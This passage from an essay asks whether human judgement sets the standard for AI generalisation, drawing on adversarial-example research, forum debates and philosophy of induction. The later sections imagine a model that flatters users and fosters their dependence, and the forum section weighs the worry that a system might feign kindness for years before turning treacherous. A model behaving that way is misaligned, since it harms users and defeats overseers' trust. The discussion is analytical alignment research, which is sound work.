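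*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that extra exploration can help. But Leike and Hutter warn that one of the known remedies requires an agent to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. They accept that the machine behind their prior is unnatural, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we allow only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, we then have to choose the standard machine, which raises the same problem.

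Formal simplicity therefore picks out one extension only relative to a chosen machine. It doesn't follow that the choice has to rest on human judgement, because an engineer could try several machines and keep the one whose predictions had done best. Predictive success would then be the real standard.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a more ambitious alternative, is that certain concepts are useful to almost any learner because of how the world works, so different learners converge on them. For example, anyone predicting how a gas will push on a piston can ignore the positions of individual molecules and track temperature and pressure. *Broadening the training set for alignment* mentions John Wentworth's argument that people disagree about how hard alignment is partly because they disagree about whether there are natural abstractions for things like goodness or humans.

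Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented under Yudkowsky's post that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He thought a superintelligent machine would therefore not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, though it might still fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal.

If the hypothesis is true of a concept, people are only one of many kinds of learner that would find it, and the way they extend it is correct because they discovered the concept rather than defined it. The hypothesis is more plausible for "temperature" than for "fork", which depends on how people eat. The hypothesis is hard to test with language models, because they learned from human writing and might share human concepts for that reason alone. Networks that learn from photographs give a better test, although people usually label the photographs.

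### Patterns that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A network may correctly label a photograph of a dog, then call it a cat after small changes to the pixels. For years many researchers thought such mistakes were flukes of the training data or of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of them come from patterns that actually predict the label.

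They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it remains so after an opponent makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over the allowed changes δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

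A useful feature is *non-robust* if an opponent can change a photograph so that the feature points away from the correct label. Researchers choose which changes to allow, since the photographs don't determine this. They usually allow only changes that leave people seeing the same thing, so the definition of "robust" depends partly on human perception.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are enough for learning. They altered each photograph in an ordinary training set slightly, so that an existing network assigned it a new label, and then gave it that label. To a person, the resulting set looked wrongly labelled throughout, with a dog marked "cat", for example. They trained new networks on these photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

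| Photographs used for training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version in the last row, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "horse", so a person who learned from what she could see would apply the wrong name to almost every test photograph. The networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In the random version, some visible information may have leaked into the altered photographs and raised the score a little. Such leakage can't explain the result with fixed labels, because there the visible information pointed to the wrong answer.

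Different networks also seem to learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs of network on the altered photographs with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this sort of convergence, except that here the networks converged on patterns people can't see.

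Predictive success on ordinary photographs gives no reason to call it an error to rely on these patterns. Suppose a network finds tumours from a faint texture that no radiologist can see, and biopsies confirm its answers. The radiologists would have applied the label "tumour" differently, and they would have been wrong. The claim that people define correct generalisation can allow for this mistake only if it refers to what the radiologists would say after seeing the biopsies.

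The altered dog is different because the image is still a photograph of a dog, so "cat" is false of the animal photographed. If the label is about the animal, "cat" is an error regardless of what anyone sees. But the training photographs don't establish that the label is about the animal, since the invisible pattern and the animal appeared together in them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon in this sense, and that models will be robust and interpretable only if designers explicitly build human priors into training.

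Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects these results with Goodman's riddle and argues that some useful patterns may still be bad ones to theorise with. Some might be real features of the world that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect. Others might be artefacts of how deep networks process images, like lens flare in a photograph, which can help someone predict where the sun was but comes from the camera's lens rather than the scene. Buckner thinks researchers urgently need a theory that distinguishes the two, since predictive success alone doesn't.

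Later experiments offer one way to draw part of this distinction without asking people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed that a truly useful pattern should help a network under several training methods. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. For each method, they divided a network's accuracy with only one kind of feature by its accuracy with the original images, then took the lowest of the four results.

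On CIFAR-10, the lowest result was 0.791 for the robust features, which people can generally recognise, and 0.307 for the non-robust ones, which look like noise. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a second set of photographs, where the non-robust features kept about 65% of the original accuracy when networks trained with labels, but less than 15% under the least favourable method. Adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method seldom fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning.

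This is evidence against the second step of the four-step argument, because a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion favours roughly the features that people use. It also gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, since the visible features remain useful when the learning method changes. That support is limited because Li and colleagues extracted both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels, which may have put the noise-like patterns at a disadvantage under other learning methods, and they obtained the robust features from networks trained to withstand changes that people chose. The tumour example also shows that the standard could be too strict, because a pattern that only one method can use might still predict tumours.

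The robust features have not proved very robust, either. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that networks trained in the ordinary way on photographs containing mainly such features resisted attack. Li and colleagues found that most of this resistance disappeared under stronger attacks or other training methods. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 2.0% accuracy under attack for a network trained on such photographs, against 61.6% for one trained directly on adversarial examples. They did reproduce Ilyas and colleagues' main result, that networks can learn to label ordinary photographs from ones that look wrongly labelled.

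Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If an alteration also changed the other networks' answers, it had probably used a pattern in the data. If it changed only the attacked network's answer, they called the example a bug. They then made examples to fool only the attacked network and applied the flips, crops and colour changes used in its training. This restored the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. A sizeable share of the examples made with very small alterations were bugs, while most of those made with larger alterations used shared patterns. The researchers think there is a continuum between the two kinds of example.

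An engineer can reject a network's answer as a bug without consulting anyone's concept of a dog when four other networks with the same design and training give a different answer, and rotating the picture may be enough to change it. She can't reject a pattern this way if the other networks use it too. If a network labels a dog "cat" because of a faint texture, the label is wrong for the animal but may be right for the texture, and whoever set the task has to say which of them the label was meant to describe.

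## The objection that the reasoning is circular

The argument that AI systems should generalise as people do because people generalise well is circular if "generalising well" just means generalising as people do. In that case, its premise is only that people generalise as people do, which would be true however they did it. If "well" has a meaning of its own, such as making predictions that come true, then people, like any other learner, may or may not meet the standard. Their judgements can be good evidence of what the standard requires, but a machine that disagreed with all of them might still be right.

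The standard metre shows the difference. From 1889 to 1960 the metre was, by definition, the distance between two lines on a platinum-iridium bar near Paris. The bar was a sensible choice because the alloy was hard and stable, and other countries could have copies. But nobody could have discovered by measuring the bar that it was one metre long, since it would have been one metre long whatever length its makers had given it. People could still find fault with it as a standard, and in 1960 an international conference replaced it with a fixed number of wavelengths of light, which laboratories could reproduce more precisely and without access to the bar.

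We may have similarly good reasons to choose people as the standard for AI. We can ask people questions, and they will have to live with what AI systems do. Neither reason assumes that people are accurate, so neither is circular.

Defining "well" independently of how people generalise avoids the circularity, but then people might turn out to generalise badly. Dale and Saad think that, given how people have behaved in the past, an AI system aligned with human preferences might be as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Anyone who agrees is already judging human conduct by a standard other than what most people did.

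### "Correctly compared to what?"

The comments on *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a forum post by Noosphere89, include an argument about this circularity. He has since added a note to the title saying that he doesn't endorse this version and will replace it. The exchange is still useful because he tried several ways to state his claim without circular reasoning.

Noosphere89 had argued that the brain's innate reward system, which makes some experiences rewarding from birth, is extremely reliable at giving people their values. Almost everyone ends up with empathy for friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge. He thought AI developers play the same role for the machines they train, and can read and change every number inside a network. He therefore concluded that developers should be able to give machines values reliably too.

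A critic replied that good behaviour in training is very weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere, because there is no reason the generalisation we want should be the natural one. Noosphere89 answered that people had learned human values correctly, and had not just found ways to trick their reward systems. The critic called this a tautology, because we infer human values from what people do. If people had tricked their reward systems, we would have inferred different values from their behaviour and found that they followed those too. Drug addiction is a possible counterexample to Noosphere89's claim, but an optimist could answer that most people are not addicts, and we decide which values are normal by looking at what most people do.

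Noosphere89 then narrowed the claim to say that people generalise correctly from limited examples of something like empathy for their own group. He added that almost any other value could replace empathy in this claim. The critic asked, "correctly compared to what?"

He answered that people rarely turn treacherous. They do not act kindly for 25 years to keep on good terms with their parents and then start killing members of their own group. This is a better answer than the critic allowed, because it compares a person's later behaviour with her earlier behaviour, and the two could have differed. The critic mainly replied that the evidence was weak. People worry that an AI system would turn treacherous because it could gain enormous power by doing so, but almost nobody can gain enormous power that way, and some of those who can do try. If everyone had a button that would let them take over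 the world, but only after 25 years of pretending to be kind, some people would certainly press it.

The critic also thought that people condemn this kind of treachery partly because cultures that practised it did not succeed. If it had helped cultures succeed, most people might now practise it and think it right. He sorted traits into four kinds to show how hard it would be to find a failure under Noosphere89's way of counting.

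| Trait | Critic's example | How an optimist could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Empathy | Correct generalisation |
| Uncommon and bad | Psychopathy | Mostly correct generalisation, since the trait is rare |
| Uncommon and good | Boundless compassion | No failure, since the aim was ordinary human values, not rare ideals |
| Common and bad | Selfishness, laziness, rudeness | Correct generalisation, since the trait isn't so bad after all or is a normal part of human values |

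Only a trait that was both terrible and common would be evidence against the optimist's view. The critic thought we could never observe one, because a society where people commonly did what they found terrible would not last. If the behaviour did the society no great harm, it would either become rare or stop seeming bad.

The table is the critic's guess at how an optimist would respond, and an optimist could avoid the circularity by saying in advance that widespread selfishness would count as a failure. The critic also goes too far in suggesting that people's standards simply follow common practice. Abolitionists condemned slavery while it was still common and profitable, and they persuaded many people who had grown up with it. People can therefore judge a common practice by standards other than how common it is, even if those standards are also human.

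The critic himself listed some observations that could have turned out differently: how much people's behaviour varies from one person to another or in unusual situations, how much outside pressure they need to behave well, and how far their stated preferences differ from the ones their actions reveal. He didn't think any of this bore on AI alignment, but it offers a way to avoid the tautology. Suppose a researcher asks people what they would do with a lost wallet, then leaves wallets where the same people will find them. The claim that people act on the values they profess could fail this test, so it isn't true by definition.

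The critic most wanted to see how people behave when they can do anything they like without being punished. Such cases are rare, and records of them are rarer, since a record can lead to punishment. He suspected that people do not reliably behave well in these situations, but admitted that the evidence would be skewed, because someone who goes to the trouble of escaping all consequences probably has a reason for wanting to escape them. Most ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence either way, because keeping her friends and avoiding prison would serve a person whatever her values were.

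### The reply from the brain's reward system

Noosphere89's most serious attempt to avoid the circularity was an account of how people get their values. In this account, the genome supplies only a weak prior, such as a slight disposition against killing members of one's own group. The reward system then strengthens some behaviour and weakens other behaviour, by something like the methods used to train neural networks. Because it acts directly on the brain's connections, it can make targeted changes, and by age 25 a person's values closely match the ones it was reinforcing. He said his claim was about the brain's internal workings, not behaviour, and would be false if the reward system did not work this way.

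He also imagined an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who somehow understood the reward system. This anthropologist could have predicted that people would continue to feel empathy for their own group, have parental instincts and want revenge, and these predictions would have held up well.

The critic asked how anyone knows which values the reward system evolved to produce. If the answer comes from watching people, we know only which values it tends to produce, not which ones it evolved to produce. He compared this to a magician who looks at the card you picked and then announces that it is the one he meant you to pick, which leaves no trick to explain. The critic also doubted that the reward system evolved to produce everything people end up valuing. If living among other people tends to make a person cooperative anyway, evolution has no need to build cooperativeness into the brain.

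One critic summed up the argument as "f(x) == f(x), therefore y". Noosphere89 replied that his own argument compared two different things, since he also relied on research into machine learning and the brain.

That reply would work if we could learn from the research what the reward system reinforces, without inferring it from people's values. For some simple drives, we can. Physiologists know that certain cells respond to the concentration of salt in the blood, and that activating the thirst circuits makes an animal drink. They therefore know what the thirst system responds to without measuring how much anyone drinks, and could discover that someone's drinking no longer matched what that system responds to. Empathy is different. Another commenter, whose main research is on this question, thought that the part of the reward system behind compassion and following norms might amount to a few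 hundred lines of code, but said that nobody knows what they are.

So the reply avoids circularity in principle but not yet in practice, because testing the claim would require knowledge that the anthropologist in the story has but no real person does. The critic could also explain the predictions differently. Empathy for one's own group, care for one's children and revenge were all useful to people who needed to keep their influence over others, and an anthropologist who knew only that could have made the same predictions.

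Even with the missing knowledge, we could conclude only that people's values match what their reward systems reinforce. Revenge is one of Noosphere89's own examples of reliable learning, and a person who can't let go of a grudge may have learned exactly what her reward system reinforced. We could call that "correct" and still not know whether a machine should learn it too.

### Contraception, ice cream and evolution's goal

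The standard for judging how a machine generalises is usually what its designers intended. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway. This was misgeneralisation, because the researchers had meant it to get the coin. The term is harmless as long as the designers' intention is clear, though some people dislike it because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalise.

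People have no designer in this sense, but some writers on AI risk give evolution that role. *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* quotes Nate Soares, who expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend much further than its good behaviour does. His main analogy is with natural selection, which favoured our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives. Hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough, but when people became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start pursuing it and instead invented condoms, so on this view they are an example of how training can fail.

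Quintin Pope, whose replies Noosphere89 relied on, thinks the analogy misdescribes what happened, because no individual was both "trained" in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one. If the same people had pursued gazelle meat in training and ice cream in deployment, their behaviour in training would not have predicted their behaviour in deployment at all. But evolution changes genomes, and it mostly does not pass on the skills and values that one generation learns. Someone alive today learns afresh in a new environment. She eats ice cream, finds it rewarding, and becomes more likely to eat it again.

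This is why Pope puts "misgeneralised" in scare quotes. The person's learning has not gone wrong, since rewards are supposed to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. In his view there was no test environment, because a person keeps learning from rewards throughout her life. She would have misgeneralised if she had learned from ice cream that she liked licking cold things and then, on a winter day, put her tongue on a metal pole. Pope also says that whatever evolution "intended" hardly matters for AI, because developers can directly choose a system's training data and rewards, which evolution could not do.

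Contraception fits Pope's account too. People find sex rewarding whether or not it leads to children, so a couple who use condoms are doing what their own rewards have reinforced. The table shows how the judgement depends on the standard used.

| Standard | Eating ice cream | Using contraception |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on as many copies of one's genes as possible | A failure if it harms health enough to matter | Usually a failure |
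| Doing what the person's own rewards have reinforced | A success | A success |
| Doing what the person would endorse after reflection | Depends on the person | Usually a success |

A biologist can check the first row by counting descendants, without relying on anyone's opinion, so it is a real discovery that people do not maximise their fitness. But counting descendants cannot show that fitness was the goal people should have extended to modern life. In an environment without contraception, sex and reproduction went together, so the record of past selection fits both "have sex" and "have descendants", much as the labelled photographs fitted both rules about huskies. Natural selection had no intentions that could settle which description is correct, so anyone who says that people misgeneralised evolution's goal has chosen one description of that goal.

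One of Pope's opponents thought that evolution and a lifetime of learning can both count as training. He compared evolution to a language model's long initial training, and a human life to what happens when the model reads a particular prompt. If that comparison is right, the gap between what selection favoured and what people now want is again a warning about AI. The two sides could agree on every fact about ice cream, because they disagree mostly about which human process resembles the training of an AI system.

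Pope's reading removes one argument for pessimism, but it does not support the claim that people extend their values well to new cases. On his account, people like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, which he says is no surprise. Their liking it therefore doesn't show how they handle cases they weren't trained on. Evidence that values carry over would have to come from cases where people met something new and acted well before any reward could teach them to.

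### Goodman's harmless circle

Nelson Goodman faced a similar charge of circularity in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and accepted it. He argued that we justify a rule of inference by pointing to the good inferences it allows, and justify a particular inference by pointing to the rule. He called this circle "a virtuous one" because we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. The result is reflective equilibrium, which Goodman thought needed no further justification.

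Suppose someone accepts the rule that whatever has happened every day so far will keep happening every day. She has woken up every morning of her life, so the rule implies that she will never die. She rejects that conclusion and amends the rule. Later she hears about a man who smoked until he was 95 and concludes that smoking is safe. Then she remembers another rule she accepts, against generalising from a single case, and gives up the conclusion.

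Human judgement is a more informative standard than the metre bar, which could never turn out to be the wrong length. If a village sets its time by the average of ten clocks, anyone can discover that one clock is ten minutes slow, because it disagrees with the average, but nobody in the village can discover that the average is slow. On Goodman's view, a particular judgement or rule can be wrong in the same way as a single clock. "This person generalised badly" is then a real claim, even though human judgement is the only standard. But the claim that people's judgements as a whole are correct, once they have finished adjusting them, is empty, because there is no other standard to check them against.

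If Goodman is right, people's adjusted judgements can serve as the standard for AI without vicious circularity, as long as no one cites the quality of those judgements as the reason for using them. The process of adjustment must also remove serious mistakes, and two of Goodman's critics argued that it might not.

The main example in Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett's *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980) is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. If someone accepts this as a general rule and always bets on tails after several heads, her rule and her judgements agree, so Goodman's test gives her no reason to change either. Stich and Nisbett quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée that taught the fallacy as a principle about throwing dice, so the mistake is not just carelessness.

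If four heads in a row make her think that tails has a 3/4 chance, she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. The true chance is still 1/2, so the ticket is worth 50 cents. If she pays 75 cents, she loses an average of 25 cents per ticket, even though her beliefs are in equilibrium.

A defender of Goodman can reply that the gambler hasn't reflected on enough. The philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished a *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which people also take account of relevant theories and the arguments for them. The gambler would then have to reconcile her rule with her own losses and with the fact that past tosses don't affect the next one. This is a good reply, but it relies on facts about coins. The more the process depends on such facts, the more it is a way of finding out what is true, and the less people's agreement makes their judgements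 correct. Wide equilibrium also doesn't guarantee the right correction, since a determined gambler could decide that the coins were biased or that she had been unlucky.

Stich and Nisbett proposed that we judge inferences by the reflective equilibrium of experts. This deals with the gambler, since statisticians reject her rule, but it reduces the circularity without removing it. We still need a way to tell who the experts are, and a reader who trusted textbooks might have chosen Coppée. If we pick experts by how well their predictions turn out, the underlying standard is predictive success. If we pick them because other experts respect them, a whole profession could agree and still be wrong. Proposals to defer to an amplified judgement face the same choice, since someone has to decide which kinds of information and assistance improve a person's judgement rather than merely change it.

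### Whether experiments can show people to be irrational

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used an idea close to Goodman's to argue that experiments could not show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. He compared reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out the rules of English from what native speakers find acceptable, so it makes little sense to say that those speakers have the rules wrong. Speakers make slips when they are tired or lose track of a long sentence, but these are failures of *performance*, not of their underlying *competence*.

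Cohen thought that theories of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions in the same way. A philosopher who wants to know which inferences are valid has to begin with the ones that seem valid to people, and a psychologist who wants to describe how people reason when nothing interferes has to use the same intuitions. Cohen concluded that the two theories can't conflict. If an experiment seems to reveal irrationality, the participants may have fallen for an illusion or never learned the relevant mathematics, or the experimenters may have judged them by the wrong rule.

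Cohen applied this to a problem about cabs that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had used. One company runs 85% of a town's cabs and another runs 15%. A witness to an accident says the cab belonged to the smaller company, and tests show that he identifies the company correctly 80% of the time. If cabs from both companies are equally likely to have accidents, then in 100 such accidents he would correctly name the smaller company 12 times and wrongly name it 17 times. The chance that he is right is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%, but most people say it is about 80%.

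Cohen thought the common answer was defensible because a court wants to know about this cab on this occasion, and the number of cabs each company runs may have no bearing on that. He has a point if the smaller company's drivers might be much more reckless. But if the two companies' drivers are equally careful, anyone who bets at 80% in many such cases will lose money, just as the gambler does. Whether the participants were mistaken depends on facts about accidents, which can't be learned from their intuitions.

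Replying to Cohen, Kahneman asked who should be the arbiter when people's intuitions conflict. He and Tversky published an example two years later. They described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. In one version 85% of participants chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They also gave 58 people both this argument and the argument that Linda resembled a feminist bank teller more than she resembled a bank teller. About 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

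Cohen could call this a failure of performance, and with more time many participants might have changed their minds. But on his view, people who correct themselves had sound competence, and for those who don't, something must still be interfering, so little evidence can count against people. Noosphere89's critic made the same complaint about Noosphere89's four kinds of trait. It would be fairer to decide in advance how much time and help people get, and to treat the judgement they then reach as their considered one, even if it turns out to be wrong.

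Other critics attacked Cohen's claim that the two theories have the same source. Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), argued that our account of good reasoning comes from a wide equilibrium, which includes philosophy and science as well as ordinary intuitions, while the study of how people actually reason belongs to psychology. On this view, the two accounts can differ, and an experiment can reveal the difference. Statistics is a good example, since mathematicians developed probability theory over centuries and still find some of its results surprising.

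Even if Cohen was right, his conclusion would give AI developers little reason to copy people's answers. He defended people's competence, but a model trained on human answers learns from their performance, which also reflects slips, illusions and gaps in education. A developer who wanted the model to learn only the competence would have to judge which answers were mistakes.

The examples against Goodman and Cohen all come from subjects where something outside human judgement can show that people are wrong. The gambler loses money, and a count of accidents would show how often the witness is right. No count or wager would settle whether to break a promise to a dying friend, so Goodman's account is harder to refute for values than for coins. But if everyone made the same mistake about values, and it survived reflection, it would also be much harder to detect than the gambler's fallacy.

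## Extending human values to new situations

The claim that people define correct generalisation is more convincing for values than for tanks or tumours, because someone with mistaken values, unlike the gambler, may never lose anything as a result. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether it was cruel to leave a dog outside all night. They can look up the temperature and ask a vet how much the dog suffered. If they agree on those facts and still disagree about whether it was cruel, they have nothing left to measure that would settle the question.

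People can accept human generalisation as a standard for different reasons. Some think moral truth is what people would endorse. Others think moral truth doesn't depend on anyone, but that human judgement is our only evidence about it. People who hold this second view have to allow that everyone might be wrong, a possibility supported by evolutionary debunking arguments. An engineer checking a machine's values is in much the same position on either view, because she can compare its judgements only with those of people.

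### Why mistaken beliefs are easier to correct

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, illustrated the difference with two imaginary models in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026). One has wrongly learned from its training data that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with a 2. Asked for the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, it might answer 2.699 instead of 3.699. But 10 to the power of 2.699 is 500, so the answer will conflict with the model's other calculations. If it is designing a suspension bridge, its simulation of the bridge in a storm will go wrong. A capable model whose goal is a bridge that stands will look for the error, find it, and learn to ignore its bias towards 2.

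The other model trained on examples meant to teach it to be nice, but the people rating its answers sometimes rewarded flattery. It has come to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this, it may decide to get rid of the desire for dependence, but it may equally decide to get rid of the niceness or blend the two into something new. Its decision will follow from the values it already has, because no external failure, such as a collapsed bridge, will show it that it wants the wrong thing.

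Trainers could try to give the model a further desire to have whatever values they intended. Bushnaq replies that they would also have to instil this desire accurately enough for it to override its other desires, and that nothing in the world will correct it if it is slightly off.

He sees the same pattern in people. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers, but it hinders a student in a mathematics test. The student knows this and tries to stay calm, because she wants to pass. People who use contraception don't similarly want to bring their desires back into line with reproduction.

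Bushnaq also argues that training can produce ability in many more ways than it can produce human values. Engineers who accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still make it more knowledgeable. Almost any task rewards some kind of competence, but only human judgements reward human values, and mistakes in those judgements teach the wrong values. Training might even select against a model with good values. Such a model might stop partway through ten million calculus problems to assess whether it should be doing something better, and training would then favour a model whose only goal was to finish them.

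This argument relies on imagined cases, and the contrast is less sharp than the two models make it seem. The world corrects a false belief only if someone acts on it and notices what happens. A model could be wrong about the diet of an extinct bird forever. The world can also correct many values, because people value most things partly as a means to something else. If the flattering model also cared about its users' health, it could discover that dependent users become lonely and ill, and would then have a reason to stop flattering them. But it could not discover in this way that it ought to care about their health, so Bushnaq's contrast holds for the things a system values for their own sake.

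Nate Soares had already put forward the idea that abilities will outrun good behaviour in *A central AI alignment problem* in 2022. Some people have argued the reverse, at least for educated and thoughtful adults. They think such adults form their goals in terms of concepts, such as fairness, that they can apply to new situations. If engineers could specify a machine's goals through concepts it had already learned, its goals might carry over well too. A participant in the discussion that led to Bushnaq's post thought that language models probably already have a decent idea of human values, because they need one to predict what people write. Bushnaq can accept this, because a model can know exactly what people value and still not be motivated by it, as might be true of the flattering model.

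### Whether people have simply not been pushed far enough

That discussion began with a remark that many proposals for aligning AI include a step that relies on "magic" out-of-distribution generalisation. For example, trainers reward a model for good answers to questions they can check, then hope it will also answer well when they can't. Or they train one model to explain another's internal workings, using only questions whose answers they already know, and hope that its other explanations are true. The remark came with a recommendation that researchers avoid such steps, show that their own proposal needs less magic than its rivals, or test the step until they understand it.

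One reply was that forecasts of AI capabilities often rely on the same kind of step. Another was that someone who ruled out all such steps in advance would have expected neural networks not to work at all. Training on enough good examples did work for predicting text, and people could only find that out by trying it.

In a more interesting reply, someone asked whether the remark also applied to people. People may have a special ability to generalise from little data, in which case alignment researchers should try to find out how it works. Or people may be as bad at this as any neural network, and seem good only because they have rarely had to deal with unfamiliar situations. In that case, copying them will not help, and researchers need a plan that does not depend on such an ability.

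Bushnaq answered that such an ability probably exists, but that by default it helps only with capabilities. A better learner would work out the logarithms sooner, but it would have no more reason to drop its goal of having dependent users.

For beliefs, experimenters can test whether people fail in unfamiliar situations, as Dubey and colleagues did with their redrawn video games. For values, the question is harder to state. If the correct extension of people's values is whatever they would endorse, they cannot get it wrong, however unfamiliar the situation. They may still fail by having no answer, giving a different one each time, or contradicting each other. In a related exchange, one commenter wrote that people are the only valid source of how their values should extend, but that a person as she is now doesn't determine the answer. She could develop in many directions, and someone has to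 decide which counts as the natural continuation.

### Why Carlsmith says "human-like"

Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of the human standard for values in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks much of philosophy is an attempt to generalise out of distribution. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then try the definition on strange cases. Suppose a stopped clock shows three o'clock and someone happens to look at it at three. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time. The philosopher can then revise the definition or reject the intuition, hoping to reach a reflective equilibrium.

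AI systems will have to extend human concepts to many cases that nobody has considered. Carlsmith suspects that often there is no objectively correct way to do this, although people still care how it is done. They may also be unable to describe how they want it done, since that could be complicated and depend on accidents of human psychology. He gives the example of medical experiments on pigs, which moral theories disagree about. Even people who start from the same theory may disagree once they refine its concepts. Someone may still want the question settled by a particular way of refining those concepts because it is, in some sense, her own.

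For this reason Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than "good" or "correct" philosophy. If there is a correct way to extend moral concepts, any sufficiently intelligent being might find it, as it might find the same mathematics. If human ways of extending them are contingent, intelligence alone will not lead a machine to them, and teaching them would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching science. Carlsmith leaves open whether there are correct answers. He adds that the contingency may extend beyond ethics, since whether we keep using an old concept after science changes our picture of the world may also depend on our habits.

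If Carlsmith is right, a machine that disagrees with people about pigs need not have made a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a visitor from another planet has all our evidence, reasons perfectly, and concludes that loyalty to friends is a superstition. On his view, we might have no argument that would persuade the visitor, but we would still have reason not to put it in charge of our affairs. On this basis, the human standard isn't circular, because it rests on these values being ours and requires no claim that people are good at anything.

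But it also means that nobody can recommend the standard to an outsider, or to a person who doesn't identify with it. Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy, even after reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy a machine should follow to the familiar question of whom it should be aligned to, and assumes only that the answer to each is some person or group. This is reasonable for his purpose of describing a technical problem that every answer shares, but it leaves "human-like" without a definite meaning wherever people's ways of reflecting differ.

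Carlsmith expects a highly capable system to know how people would extend their concepts, but he worries that it may not be disposed to extend them that way itself. This may be unusually hard to check in ethics. Researchers can't yet test a forecast about 2035, but they can grade the same forecaster on shorter-term forecasts. In ethics, they can observe that opinions have converged, but they can't determine from that whether the opinions are right.

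He also warns against exaggerating the problem. People can see without subtle philosophy that a machine shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and he thinks a machine can be safe even if its motives are somewhat alien. A machine can often ask people what to do about a hard case. In many hard cases, the features that make the case hard also make it matter less. For example, someone who values life may not know whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make her doubt it also give her less reason to care about it.

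His main exception is manipulation. People will talk to systems that could influence them in ways they don't understand, and will want those systems not to manipulate them. To comply, a system must decide which new kinds of influence count as manipulation, and decide as people would if they understood how they were being influenced. It can't simply ask them, because it may be unclear whether the way it phrases the question is itself manipulative. People also can't postpone the problem until better AI systems can help with it, since they would already be relying on those systems not to manipulate them.

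### Value generalisation

Another alignment researcher has built a research programme around this skill and calls it *value generalisation*, the ability to carry goals across changes in how one describes the world. The account starts from the fact that people state their goals using the concepts they use to describe the world. The goal "save lives", for example, relies on the concept of a life. Which concepts someone uses depends on her purposes. A geologist has many categories for rocks, while a doctor out for a walk may notice only whether they are in her way. When someone's description of the world changes, her goals may no longer have a clear meaning. A machine that came to describe everything in terms of quantum fields would need some way to work out what "prevent human suffering" required. A person would face the same problem if she had to decide whether an imperfect computer copy of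 a human mind was human.

One difference between facts and values is when a machine can drop a concept. If a machine is designed only to predict events, it can replace the concept "human" with a better one, and the accuracy of its predictions will show whether the change was right. But if it is supposed to protect people, its goals still need that concept, or something that fills the same role, even when the concept is no longer useful for prediction.

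The researcher distinguishes three approaches. In *naive* generalisation, a system applies the categories it has learned to new situations, like the classifier that treated snow as a sign of a wolf. In *guided* generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so most of the good judgement comes from them. In *explicit* generalisation, the system has a reliable method for extending concepts as people do, and benefits from human oversight without depending on it.

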